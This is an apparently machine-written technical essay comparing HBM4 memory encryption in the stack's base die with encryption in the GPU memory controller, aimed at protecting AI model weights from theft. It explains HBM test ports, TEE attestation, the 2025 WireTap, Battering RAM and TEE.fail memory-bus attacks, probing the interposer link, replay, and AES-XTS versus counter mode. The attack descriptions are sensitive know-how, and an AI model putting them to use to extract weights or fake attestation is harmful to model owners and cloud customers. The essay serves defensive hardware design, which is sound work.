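# Encrypting HBM4 in the Memory Stack's Base Die or in the GPU's Memory Controller

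## How HBM4 is built and where data can be exposed

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, the kind used for a computer's working memory. The stack sits in the same package as a processor, usually a GPU, and supplies it with data much faster than memory chips on a circuit board could. AI accelerators depend on HBM to hold a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which the GPU reads repeatedly while the model runs. Anyone who copied all the weights out of HBM would have the model.

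Encryption is the usual defence against that kind of copying, and either the GPU or the base die could do it. The base die is the chip at the bottom of each memory stack, and for most of HBM's history it held little beyond wiring, signal drivers and test circuits. HBM4, whose standard came out in April 2025, brought base dies made with the kind of manufacturing process used for processors. The next version lets customers add their own circuits, which could include an encryption engine. No announced product has one in the base die yet, so any comparison of the two options still rests mostly on published designs and argument.

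### The stack and its figures

An HBM4 stack has four, eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM dies on top of one base die. Each die is a single piece of silicon, and vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the silicon to connect them. Micron, one of the three companies that make HBM, counted about 5,000 TSVs per DRAM layer in HBM2E, an earlier generation, including those for power and ground. A GPU package holds several stacks, which sit beside the GPU die on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries wiring. The short, dense traces between a stack's base die and the GPU die form the interposer link. Each end of the link has a PHY, the circuitry that drives and receives the electrical signals. The memory controller sits behind the GPU's PHY and turns the processor's reads and writes into DRAM commands. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) says that all current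 HBM systems keep the complete controller on the processor's side.

The standards body JEDEC gives each HBM4 stack 2,048 data lines running at up to 8 gigabits per second. The bandwidth follows directly:

2,048 lines × 8 Gb/s = 16,384 Gb/s, and 16,384 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 TB/s.

The largest stack has sixteen 32-gigabit dies and holds 64 GB. At full speed, its full contents could cross the link in about 31 milliseconds. Products already run faster than the standard requires. Micron's *High-bandwidth memory*, a product page, lists a twelve-die, 36 GB stack at more than 11 Gb/s per line and more than 2.8 TB/s.

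| Generation | Data lines | Rate per line | Bandwidth per stack | Channels | Process for the base die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 16 | DRAM |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | about 2 TB/s | 32 | moving to logic |
| HBM4E | 2,048 | 12 Gb/s | about 3 TB/s | 32 | logic |

The channels in the table work independently, and each HBM4 channel has two pseudo-channels, for a total of 64 pseudo-channels with 32 data lines each. A single access moves 32 bytes, or 256 bits, so each line carries eight bits, which takes one nanosecond. If each weight occupies two bytes, one access delivers 16 weights.

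### One read, from the cells to the controller

When the GPU needs a block of weights, the controller translates each address into a channel, a pseudo-channel, a bank, a row and a column. The request waits in a queue until its bank is free. The controller then sends an activate command across the interposer link to open the row, followed by a read command to select the column. Consecutive addresses can go to different channels, so a large block typically comes back in pieces from all over the stack.

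The weights are stored as electric charge in the **DRAM cells**. The charge leaks, so the controller has to issue regular refresh commands to maintain it. Anyone who can send commands to the DRAM dies can read the cells' contents. Software alone can also corrupt the contents by activating one row often enough to flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called RowHammer. HBM4 includes refresh features meant to prevent this.

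Bits travel from the cells down the **TSVs** and through microbumps, the tiny solder joints between dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that HBM4 still uses microbumps, with hybrid bonding, a denser, solder-free way of joining dies, left for later generations. These connections run inside the stack, so an outsider would have to get into the stack to touch them.

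Every bit that the GPU reads or writes passes through the **base die**, and in a stack without encryption it does so in readable form. A circuit in the base die could copy or change the data, whether someone designed it to do that or took over a circuit built for another purpose. Unlike exposure from a tapped wire, this exposure depends on who designed and built the chip.

The **interposer link** runs between the two chips. A 2016 presentation by Loranger and Moon on testing HBM2 gives an idea of the scale. The stack had 1,728 input and output bumps spaced 55 micrometres apart, and test equipment had to contact them directly to run it at 2.133 Gb/s. Factories do this before the stack goes into a package. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* calls probing "not feasible" after that, but this refers to engineers looking for faults, not a well-funded attacker who is willing to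 ruin some hardware.

An attacker who taps one data line gets eight of the 256 bits in each access on that pseudo-channel. Reconstructing the sixteen weights requires tapping all 32 lines, and a block spread over the whole stack requires all 2,048. There are fewer command wires, and they carry row and column addresses, so an observer could follow which parts of memory the GPU reads, and in what order, even if the data were encrypted. Hiding that pattern is a separate research problem. *BOLT* (2025), a design for a data store that conceals which entries its users look up, points out that physical protection of HBM alone does not solve it.

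Finally, the bits reach the PHY and the memory controller on the **GPU die**. The controller checks them against an error-correcting code, buffers them and passes them to the compute units. The compute units need unencrypted weights for their arithmetic, so the weights exist unencrypted somewhere on this die no matter where the encryption happens.

### The test ports

Besides its normal data path, a stack has two ports for testing. Manufacturers want them because nobody can replace a faulty stack once it shares a package with a GPU. According to Cadence, a supplier of chip-design tools, bad HBM makes the whole chip useless.

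JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an early edition of the standard, describes both ports in detail. One follows IEEE 1500, a general standard for testing blocks of circuitry inside a chip. It is a slow serial port that the host processor controls, with a maximum clock speed of 50 MHz. The host can use it to check connections, run the stack's built-in memory test, repair bad cells or lanes, and read or set the registers that configure the DRAM. The port also works while the memory is in normal use.

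The 2015 edition names no instruction that simply dumps the stored data. But it reserves half of the 256 possible instruction codes for memory vendors to define, and it lets them choose the data format of the memory test. If a vendor's private instruction did allow a dump, the port's low speed would offer very little protection. Its eight serial outputs run at 50 megabits per second each, or 400 megabits per second in total, which is enough to read out an 8 GB stack in under three minutes.

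The direct-access port matters more for security. JEDEC provided it so that the vendor could reach the memory "independent of the host". It has 60 pins, and the 2015 edition requires package designers to route them straight to external pins of the package. To save pins, a package with up to four stacks may use a reduced set, with 20 pins for each stack and 18 shared by all of them. Four stacks then need 98 external pins instead of 240. Raising one particular pin switches the direct-access port on and the IEEE 1500 port off. The vendor decides what the other pins do.

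Someone who knew the vendor's commands might therefore access the memory from outside the package, without opening it or going through the GPU. JEDEC included a lock to prevent this. Setting one bit in a configuration register disables the port until power is removed, even if the memory is reset or the bit is rewritten. Removing power also stops the refreshes that preserve the data. The bit has to be set again after every start, which is the lock's weakness. A manufacturer that wants no test access at all can tie the enabling pins low.

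It is only partly clear how much of this carries over to HBM4. Synopsys, another supplier of design tools, lists an IEEE 1500 mode among the HBM4 features that its verification software covers. Direct access also appears to remain. In *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at the memory maker SK hynix, reserve space for it in a base die floorplan they drew from photographs of HBM4 dies. Neither source shows whether HBM4 keeps the rule about external pins or the lock. A security assessment of a particular GPU would have to find out how its maker wired those pins and, if there is a lock, what the start-up code does with it.

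### Why the base die changed

The first HBM standards did not require a base die. In the 2015 edition, it is an optional die where a vendor can rearrange signals and put "other functions". In practice, it became the stack's connection to the outside, with the PHY facing the processor, the TSVs leading up to the DRAM, and the test circuits. Yoon and colleagues estimate the area of these blocks on an HBM4 base die: 22 mm² for the data TSVs, 18 mm² for direct access, 24 mm² for the built-in memory test and IEEE 1500, and 25 mm² for a controller and PHY. Testing, including direct access, accounts for 42 of those 89 mm². The base die therefore has a lot of circuitry with privileged access to the memory even before anything more is added.

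Up to HBM3E, memory makers built the base die in the same type of process as the DRAM above it. DRAM processes are good at packing in storage cells but poor at dense wiring and fast logic. HBM4 doubled the interface from 1,024 to 2,048 lines, which made routing all the connections in a DRAM process "close to impossible," according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*. A logic process, the kind used to make processors, can handle the wiring and runs at a lower voltage, around 0.75 to 0.8 volts against 1.1 for HBM3E. The chip manufacturer TSMC says its new base dies are up to twice as power-efficient as the old ones. The makers take different manufacturing routes, but they made the change for the same reason, which is unrelated to security.

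Transistors in a modern logic process are small and fast enough that a base die can hold substantial circuits beyond the ones it already needs. Yogananda and Li note that one recent twelve-die HBM4 stack has a base die made in a 4-nanometre process. An encryption engine would have been slow and bulky in a DRAM process, but it is reasonable to consider putting one in a base die made in a logic process.

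### Standard and custom HBM

With standard HBM, a GPU designer cannot add its own logic to the base die, because the memory vendor supplies the whole stack and the designer connects to the interface that JEDEC specifies. With custom HBM, the customer specifies logic for the base die, while the DRAM dies above it stay standard. JEDEC also treats the two parts as separable. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that JEDEC's SPHBM4 variant keeps HBM4's DRAM dies and puts a different base die under them so that the stack can sit on a cheaper package.

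The memory makers offer customisation mainly from HBM4E, the extended version of HBM4. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that HBM4E would bring an option to customise the base die "for certain customers", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs*. The base die in HBM4 itself is made on a logic process but is usually the memory maker's own design. Some exceptions have been announced or proposed. The chip designer Marvell announced a custom HBM architecture called cHBM4 in December 2024, and Yoon and colleagues propose an accelerator with processing units in the base dies of HBM4 stacks. *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers* (Chen, 2026) reports that SK hynix began shipping samples of a twelve-layer HBM4E to major customers in June 2026.

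Customers can customize the base die in two ways. The simpler is to keep the standard HBM4E interface and add logic or caches behind it, so that the GPU can still use the stack as ordinary memory. An engine that encrypts data on its way up to the DRAM dies would fit this approach. The more ambitious way is to replace the wide interface with a narrower one and also move the memory controller into the base die. The makers have said little about security in their announcements so far. The report on Micron's plans lists "security algorithms" among the things a custom base die might contain, but it labels the whole list speculation.

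### Keys, tags and trust

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext that looks like random bits. A **key** controls the conversion, and only someone with the right key can reverse it. A common key size is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so encrypting a 64 GB stack means keeping 32 bytes secret instead of 64 GB. The key must stay somewhere an attacker cannot reach. According to *BOLT*'s summary of existing practice in accelerators with protected execution environments, either the protected part generates the key or the user supplies it over a secure channel.

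Secrecy is only part of what a memory system may need. An attacker who cannot read ciphertext can still overwrite it, and decryption will then turn the altered bits into wrong weights without any warning. The error-correcting code in the controller does not help much against this, because it exists to catch accidents and anybody can compute a valid code for false data. A **message authentication code** (MAC) closes the gap. It is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key:

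tag = MAC(key, address, data)

The chip stores the tag when it writes and recomputes it when it reads. An attacker without the key cannot produce a matching tag for their own data. Including the address in the tag calculation keeps them from moving a valid block and its tag to a different address.

One trick still works. Suppose an operator discovers a fault in a model and loads corrected weights into the same memory. An attacker who recorded an old block together with its old tag can put both back. The key and the address are right, the tag matches, and the GPU computes with the faulty weights. The missing property is **freshness**, the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. The standard remedy is a counter that goes up with every write and enters into the tag:

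tag = MAC(key, address, counter, data)

The old tag now fails the check because it was computed with an earlier counter value. But the chip must keep the counters, or a value that can verify them, where an attacker cannot reset them to earlier values. With billions of bytes to protect, this takes space and adds memory traffic. Much of the difficulty in protecting memory comes from securing the counters rather than from encryption.

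All of these guarantees depend on a set of parts working correctly, called the **trusted computing base**. A single flaw in one of these parts can be enough to break the guarantees, while a flaw elsewhere may crash the system but cannot break them. Designers therefore try to keep the set small, and they care about who made each part.

The trusted computing base depends on which die holds the key. If only the GPU die holds it, data leaves that die encrypted and stays encrypted across the interposer link, through the base die and its test circuits, and in the DRAM cells. If only the base die holds the key, data is encrypted in the TSVs and DRAM cells, but it crosses the link as plaintext, and the base die becomes part of the trusted computing base. Encrypting the link separately would protect data there too, but both dies would have to share a secret.

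## Whether memory inside the GPU package needs encryption at all

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can encrypt data entering and leaving the package, but they store it in HBM as plaintext. Nvidia and most academics who work on protecting GPUs consider the package enough protection for the memory inside. If they are right, it hardly matters whether encryption could be done in the base die or in the GPU's memory controller.

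### The case for plaintext

The question usually comes up when a company runs its model on rented cloud GPUs and does not want the provider, or anyone who breaks into the provider's systems, to copy it. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as a way to separate roles, with the cloud provider running the chip, the processor vendor securing it, and the customer controlling the data. Before sending anything, the customer checks an attestation, the chip's signed proof of which device it is and what state it is in.

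*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, says Nvidia's version should withstand software attacks, replayed data and "basic physical attacks", among other things. Basic physical attacks cover devices that tap PCIe, the connection between GPU and CPU, or DDR, the plug-in memory that the CPU uses. The white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, but it does not define where basic ends and sophisticated begins, or mention HBM by name. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an IBM and Ohio State University study of Nvidia's system, places opening the package to probe HBM or its wiring outside the threat model. It describes such attacks as technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip.

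This is a sensible boundary if attackers choose the easiest way in. Engineers routinely use PCIe analysers to debug new hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites Hermes, an earlier attack that rebuilt a neural network without loss from captured PCIe packets alone, and TunnelS, which used modified drivers to copy the contents of HBM out over idle PCIe capacity. Encrypting HBM would probably not have stopped TunnelS, because data leaving by the GPU's normal read path is decrypted on the way. The remedy is access control, which Nvidia's confidential mode provides. Encrypting HBM helps against people who have physical access to the hardware or control the base die, and they are far fewer than hackers.

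Encryption would also have to work at the memory's full speed. The eight HBM4 stacks on Nvidia's Rubin GPU supply 22 TB/s, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*. AES, the standard cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the encryption engines would have to process nearly 1.4 trillion blocks a second. Jain and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive because the GPU needs fast access to its memory, but they don't measure it.

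For encryption alone, "prohibitive" looks too strong. Server CPUs already encrypt their memory with AES-XTS, which adds no extra bits to the data, though they do so at hundreds of gigabytes per second rather than the tens of terabytes a GPU would need. Counters and tags do take up capacity and bandwidth. Yang and Jog note in *LÆGIS* that Intel's SGX, an early TEE, reserved 25% of its protected memory for them. The same share of the 432 GB on AMD's MI455X accelerator would be 108 GB. Newer schemes may need much less, but this overhead is why designers would like to be able to trust the memory.

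### What Vera Rubin and the MI455X do

Nvidia has encrypted more of the traffic outside the GPU package with each recent generation. Hopper's confidential mode for eight GPUs encrypted traffic with the CPU but left NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, in plaintext. Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin, the 2026 rack-scale platform, "encrypts every bus" across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink fabric. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise describes encryption of data travelling between GPUs and CPUs. The HBM interface is also a bus, but these descriptions concern links between packages and are not evidence that Rubin encrypts the data it stores in HBM.

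AMD's position is less clear. Its brochure for Helios, the rack built around the MI455X, lists "memory encryption" as a security feature, alongside attestation and link encryption. That could mean the HBM or the DDR memory of the rack's server CPUs, which AMD's processors have been able to encrypt for years. The launch announcement (AMD, 2026) mentions only secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and unspecified "hardware-based protections", so the MI455X can't yet be counted as an example of either encrypted or plaintext HBM. If AMD does encrypt the HBM, Jain and colleagues are wrong about the overhead, because the MI455X reads memory at 23.3 TB/s.

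The MI455X also splits the GPU across several dies. According to ServeTheHome, two dies hold six memory controllers each, and the compute units sit on other dies attached to them. Encryption in those controllers would protect the stacks and the interposer links, but the weights would still travel in plaintext from the controllers to the compute dies. A design like this relies partly on the package to protect the weights, wherever the HBM encryption is placed.

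### A design that depends on trusted HBM

Some researchers now use HBM as a safe place to store data that other encryption depends on. The clearest case is LÆGIS, which Yang and Jog presented at the computer architecture conference ISCA in June 2026. It deals with GPUs that run short of memory and use the CPU's as well, moving pages of data back and forth over PCIe. In confidential mode, each page must be encrypted before it crosses, and each encryption needs a fresh number, called an initialization vector (IV), so that identical pages do not produce identical ciphertext.

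The CPU and the GPU currently synchronize their IVs by counting transfers. This avoids storing the IVs, but the CPU cannot encrypt a page until it knows the page's place in the transfer order. In one workload that Yang and Jog measured on real hardware, encryption took more than 70% of the time the CPU spent handling a batch of page requests.

LÆGIS instead gives each page its own IV and keeps the IVs in an HBM table called the IV Bank. The CPU can then encrypt pages ahead of time and in any order. In simulation, this made programs 2.22 times as fast on average, and 2.74 times as fast with a setting that fetches more pages in advance.

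In memory that an attacker could reach, such a table would need an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checks that reveals when someone has put back old values. LÆGIS leaves the tree out because it assumes that HBM is secure. The IVs are not secret, so the design would survive an attacker who could only read them. It needs nobody to be able to change them. Suppose someone reset an entry and thereby caused the system to encrypt two pages, m₁ and m₂, with the same key and IV. The two ciphertexts would then satisfy

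c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. An eavesdropper on PCIe would learn where the pages differ without having the key, and if they already knew one page they could work out the other. Tampering inside the package could in this way undo encryption outside it.

Yang and Jog give two reasons for trusting HBM. The stacks sit inside the package and are wired internally with TSVs, and nobody has publicly shown a RowHammer attack on a GPU's HBM. (GPUHammer, a recent RowHammer attack, worked on a GPU with GDDR6 memory instead.) They trace the assumption to Graviton, a 2018 paper on a GPU TEE design, which described on-package memory as extremely hard to snoop on or alter, and they list many later papers that share it. The number of papers adds little evidence, since most of them take the assumption as given in order to work on something else.

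### The 2025 attacks on server memory

Server memory was trusted in a similar way until 2025. CPUs with TEEs encrypted it, the makers excluded physical attacks from their threat models, and one research team had estimated that equipment for tapping a memory bus cost about $170,000. Three attacks in autumn 2025 cost far less. Each used a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The researchers call this board an interposer, but it is unrelated to the silicon interposer under a GPU.

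| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the board did | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | about $1,000 | Recorded traffic | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under $50 | Redirected addresses | Reading and writing of SGX memory; a false attestation on an AMD system |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Recorded traffic | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

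All three attacks succeeded against encrypted memory. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* explains that the CPU makers had chosen a fast form of encryption in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, with no tags to detect tampering and no protection against replay of old data. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, wrote known values to memory, recorded the ciphertext and built a dictionary that let them decode the secret key. They slowed the memory to 1,333 million transfers per second so that cheap equipment could keep up. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took under 45 minutes.

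Battering RAM exploited the lack of freshness protection. Its board could switch two address lines while the server was running, making two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The attackers recorded ciphertext from a protected program and replayed it into one of their own, where the processor decrypted it. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says it needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace.

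WireTap and Battering RAM did not work on DDR5, the newer memory that Intel's TDX systems use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked DDR5 systems using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Their board could observe only one memory channel, so they modified the operating system kernel to steer the data they wanted onto it. With the stolen keys, they could make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine TEE. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application outside any TEE while it passed Nvidia's checks.

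Nobody in these experiments touched a GPU's HBM, and encrypting it would not have helped, because the customer would have sent data to a machine that was never protecting that data. For many attackers, faking the machine's credentials will remain easier than opening a GPU.

The vendors did not change their threat models. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that neither software nor firmware updates can fix the problem.

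The method does not transfer directly to HBM, which has no socket where an attacker could insert a board. A stack's connections end in solder joints beneath it, inside the package. An attacker who could not slow the memory down would also have to record each line at about 8 Gb/s, six times WireTap's rate. Steering data to a chosen channel would be harder too, because in Nvidia's confidential mode the GPU runs only signed firmware and its driver runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine.

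Even so, the attacks on server memory are a reason to be wary of the phrase "technically challenging". The experts' estimate of $170,000 was too high by a factor of at least 170. Those attackers also had to get around encryption, though it was weak. Someone who managed to tap a live HBM link on one of today's Nvidia GPUs would find the weights in plaintext and would not need to build a dictionary.

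### Reaching the link, the TSVs and the cells

None of the works discussed here reports an attack on a live HBM link. Gu and colleagues list known attacks on GPU hardware, including electromagnetic leakage, flaws in GPU partitioning, cache leaks and code injection, but no probing of HBM. This is only limited evidence that the link is safe, because researchers rarely get to destroy expensive accelerators, and an intelligence agency that could carry out such an attack would keep quiet. It remains unclear whether anyone has published a successful probe of a running 2.5D package (dies mounted side by side on an interposer), or what one would cost. The comparison below is based on how the parts are built.

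The **interposer link** is probably the easiest of the three to reach physically, and its wires are large by the standards of modern chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) notes that processors made with sub-7-nanometre processes have features too small for most common circuit-editing tools, which use an ion beam to cut and redraw wiring on a finished chip. Those small features protect the logic on the GPU die, but they do much less to protect the link, whose bumps were 55 micrometres apart in HBM2.

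Because of this difference in scale, encrypting HBM makes the weights harder to steal, despite the common objection that they have to exist in plaintext on the GPU die anyway. An attacker able to open the package could try to read them from the die, but would have to work on much finer and more tangled circuits than the link, which carries the weights in an orderly stream.

The number of wires is a real obstacle. The MI455X has twelve stacks and 24,576 data lines, and it can spread consecutive addresses over all twelve stacks. An attacker would not have to tap every line at once, though. A model's weights stay unchanged in HBM for as long as the service runs, and the GPU reads them again and again. Jain and colleagues point out that an observer can therefore combine partial captures over time. If the 432 GB are spread evenly, each line carries

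432 GB ÷ 24,576 ≈ 17.6 MB,

which takes less than 20 milliseconds at the MI455X's 7.6 Gb/s. Recording time is no problem at all. The attacker's problem is to make thousands of good contacts, a few at a time, on a package that has to stay powered, cooled and working, when each contact can disturb the signal it is meant to pick up.

The **TSVs** carry the same data as the link, but to probe one, an attacker would have to get through or between DRAM dies while keeping them working. Physical probing therefore makes little sense here. However, a strong package does not protect against a malicious circuit in the base die, where all the data TSVs end.

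The DRAM cells are the hardest place to probe, because a 64 GB stack has about 550 billion of them, too many to read one by one. But they are easy to read by command, so the practical danger is an interface that accepts commands from an unauthorized person. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode disables JTAG, a common debugging port on the GPU. They give no such assurance about the memory stack's own direct-access port. If that port is reachable and unlocked, it could be an easier way in than any probe. Whether encryption would help would depend on where the encryption engine sits relative to the port.

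### An adversary with a billion dollars

All of this makes plaintext HBM a reasonable choice against thieves with ordinary means. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), version 0.1 of a draft standard, describes how AI companies could protect their most capable models against the leading state agencies by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion, a million times the cost of the TEE.fail equipment.

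The draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including accelerator memory and the compute cores, but it does not require HBM to be encrypted. The protection should detect an intrusion and may respond by erasing the data. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and they count this among the gaps between current products and their requirements. They disagree with Nvidia about whether anyone will pay to probe a package, though not obviously about how hard probing is.

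If HBM is unencrypted, tamper protection has to cover the GPU dies, every interposer link and every stack. With encryption on the GPU die, protecting secrecy would require covering only the GPU dies and the wiring between them. Encryption may be the better choice, since a dozen stacks are a large area to cover with sensors.

A good counterargument is that encrypting HBM would be a second line of defence in a building with strong physical security. The same standard puts the accelerators in guarded rooms with double-doored entrances, where two authorised people must be present at all times. An intruder could not spend weeks there with an opened GPU. A thief also could not take one away and read the weights at leisure, because they disappear from HBM soon after it loses power.

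The reply is weaker when the weights run in someone else's data centre. A hostile operator could take as long as necessary to wire a probe into a GPU, then wait for a customer to load the weights. The customer's attestation might not reveal the probe, because it proves the GPU's identity, configuration and firmware, and a probe on the memory link need not alter any of these. An agency that got at the hardware before delivery would have the same advantage, which is one reason the draft also calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during manufacture.

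A weight thief also needs to succeed only once, and can ruin a hundred GPUs while learning how. Petrie, by contrast, wants to build thousands of small locks into each AI chip so that nobody can use it without permission, and his attacker has to unlock 10,000 chips or more without damaging them. He suggests placing some of the locks in the logic layers of HBM stacks because those layers are hard to get at. That difficulty is a strong defence against someone who has to overcome it 10,000 times, but a weaker one against a weight thief.

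Waiting for a public demonstration would be risky for anyone who takes such an adversary seriously, because an encryption engine cannot be added to a GPU's path to HBM after the GPU ships. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must ask for them while the chip is still in design. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not update the memory encryption in its existing processors.

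## The case for encrypting in the GPU's memory controller

Server CPUs encrypt memory with engines in their memory controllers, and a GPU could do the same. The weights would then be encrypted everywhere outside the GPU die.

### Trusting only the processor die

This design starts from a decision about whom to trust. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's choice for SEV-SNP, its system for protecting virtual machines on rented servers. The customer has to trust the CPU die, which includes the cores, caches, memory controllers and a small security processor that manages keys, but not the memory, the wires leading to it, the devices on PCIe or the cloud provider's software. Asad and colleagues call this concentrated trust because the customer relies on far fewer parties, but completely on AMD.

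Encrypting in the GPU's memory controller is the natural choice for anyone who trusts the GPU die but not the rest of its package. People usually trust HBM because it shares the GPU's package, so the distinction matters much more here than in a server, where the memory sits on separate modules outside the CPU's package. *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs*, by Yuan, Yudha and colleagues, assumes that only the GPU chip is trusted, and that an attacker can listen on the memory wires and change what the memory holds.

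A GPU designer can also implement this approach alone. AES ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so a standard HBM4 stack can store it without any change to the interface, the base die or the DRAM. Only the GPU needs to hold a key and prove its identity to the customer. Someone who got in through the stack's direct-access port would find ciphertext, even if the GPU's maker had forgotten to lock the port. A hidden circuit in the base die would also find ciphertext. The drawback is that the stack cannot do useful arithmetic on data it cannot decrypt. *YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a serious complication for designs that compute inside the memory.

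The server makers designed their memory encryption for a somewhat different threat. In a white paper on its Total Memory Encryption (TME), Intel gives the example of a cold-boot attack, in which someone chills a memory module to slow the loss of its contents, removes it and reads it elsewhere. An attacker can't unplug an HBM stack that way. Intel and AMD both exclude taps on a running machine's memory bus from the attacks they promise to protect against, so a GPU maker that wanted to protect weights from a probe on the interposer link would have to promise more than they do, even if it used the same kind of encryption engine.

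### A write and a read

The GPU first needs a key, and either Intel's or AMD's method of generating one would work on a GPU die. When a server with Intel's TME starts, a security engine on the processor derives the key from a secret fused into that chip and a value that changes at each reboot. According to Intel's memory encryption specification (2026), neither software nor any external connection can access the key. AMD's security processor generates a separate random key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controllers over wiring that the cloud provider's software cannot use.

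The weights then arrive over PCIe, encrypted with a session key that the GPU shares with the CPU. The GPU decrypts them and may keep them in its caches as plaintext. When the controller writes 32 bytes to HBM, the engine splits them into two 16-byte AES blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights, and encrypts both with the memory key. The ciphertext crosses the interposer link, passes through the base die and up the TSVs, and is stored in the DRAM cells.

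For a read, the controller sends the address and the ciphertext comes back by the same route. The controller must correct any memory errors before decryption, because when AES is used directly, a single wrong bit turns all eight weights in the block into noise. The engine then decrypts the data and passes it to the caches and compute units. The memory key stays on the GPU die. After a restart, the GPU generates a new key, and any ciphertext recorded earlier stays unreadable.

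### AES-XTS and counter mode

Both of the usual methods make each block's ciphertext depend on its address as well as its contents. Simply applying AES with the same key to every block would turn identical blocks into identical ciphertext throughout the memory, and an observer could then see, for example, where a model has long runs of zeros.

Intel and AMD use **AES-XTS** or a close relative. For a plaintext block P, it works like this:

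T = AES(K₂, address)

C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here C is the ciphertext, K₁ and K₂ are two secret keys, and T is the tweak, a value that differs for every block. To decrypt, the controller recomputes T from the address, so it has nothing extra to store. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues) credits this saving with letting Intel and AMD encrypt all of a server's memory instead of a small protected part.

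The tweak for a given address never changes, so the same data written there produces the same ciphertext each time. WireTap's attackers used this repetition to build their dictionary. Intel (2026) acknowledges in its paper on memory protection for confidential computing that each 16-byte block forms its own dictionary. Intel promises secrecy only against someone who sees the ciphertext once, not against someone who watches it as the data changes.

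**Counter mode** adds a number that goes up with every write. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, a 2026 paper, gives it in this form:

pad = AES(K, address ‖ counter)

C = P ⊕ pad

The symbol ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Rewriting the same weights now gives different ciphertext each time. Decryption is also quicker, because the controller has the address before the data arrives. If it also has the counter, it can compute the pad while the DRAM is fetching the block, and then needs only a single XOR of the pad with the ciphertext to recover the data. With AES-XTS, the main AES step can't start until the ciphertext arrives.

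In exchange, the controller must have the right counter for every block it reads, and must never use the same pad for two different blocks of data. If the counters are in memory, an attacker who can restore an old counter value can make the controller reuse a pad, with the same result as the repeated IVs that would undermine LÆGIS. Yuan and colleagues therefore point out that counter mode needs protection against tampering just to keep data secret, whereas direct encryption such as AES-XTS does not.

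In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker could reverse the sign of a chosen weight. Under AES-XTS, the same change scrambles the whole block, so the attacker can damage the model but has little control over how.

### Fixed weights and changing data

A server that only runs a trained model writes the weights to HBM once and then reads them repeatedly. This suits AES-XTS well because every read of a block carries the same ciphertext, so an attacker who records the same block again learns nothing new.

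To build a dictionary, the attacker would have to get known data written to the same address under the same key. A dishonest cloud provider might try this by running its own jobs on the GPU before or after the customer's. A separate key for each customer would prevent this, but a key that changes only when the machine restarts would not.

Counter mode becomes simpler too. If nothing rewrites the weights, one counter value can serve for the whole model instead of millions of stored counters, and the GPU can keep it on its own die, where nobody outside can reset it. The GPU would have to raise the counter or change the key before loading a corrected version of the model. Yuan and colleagues mention earlier work by Hua and others that applied a similar idea to AI accelerators, protecting whole objects in memory instead of small blocks.

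Training is harder to protect because it changes the weights after every batch of examples, often many thousands of times. With AES-XTS, an observer on the link can compare the ciphertext of one version with that of the next. Some updates are too small to change a weight once the GPU has rounded it to 16 bits. If a block's ciphertext is the same after a write, none of its eight weights changed, which hints at where the model is still learning. That information is much less valuable than the weights themselves. Intel suggests mixing a new random value into the data at each write, but this takes extra storage.

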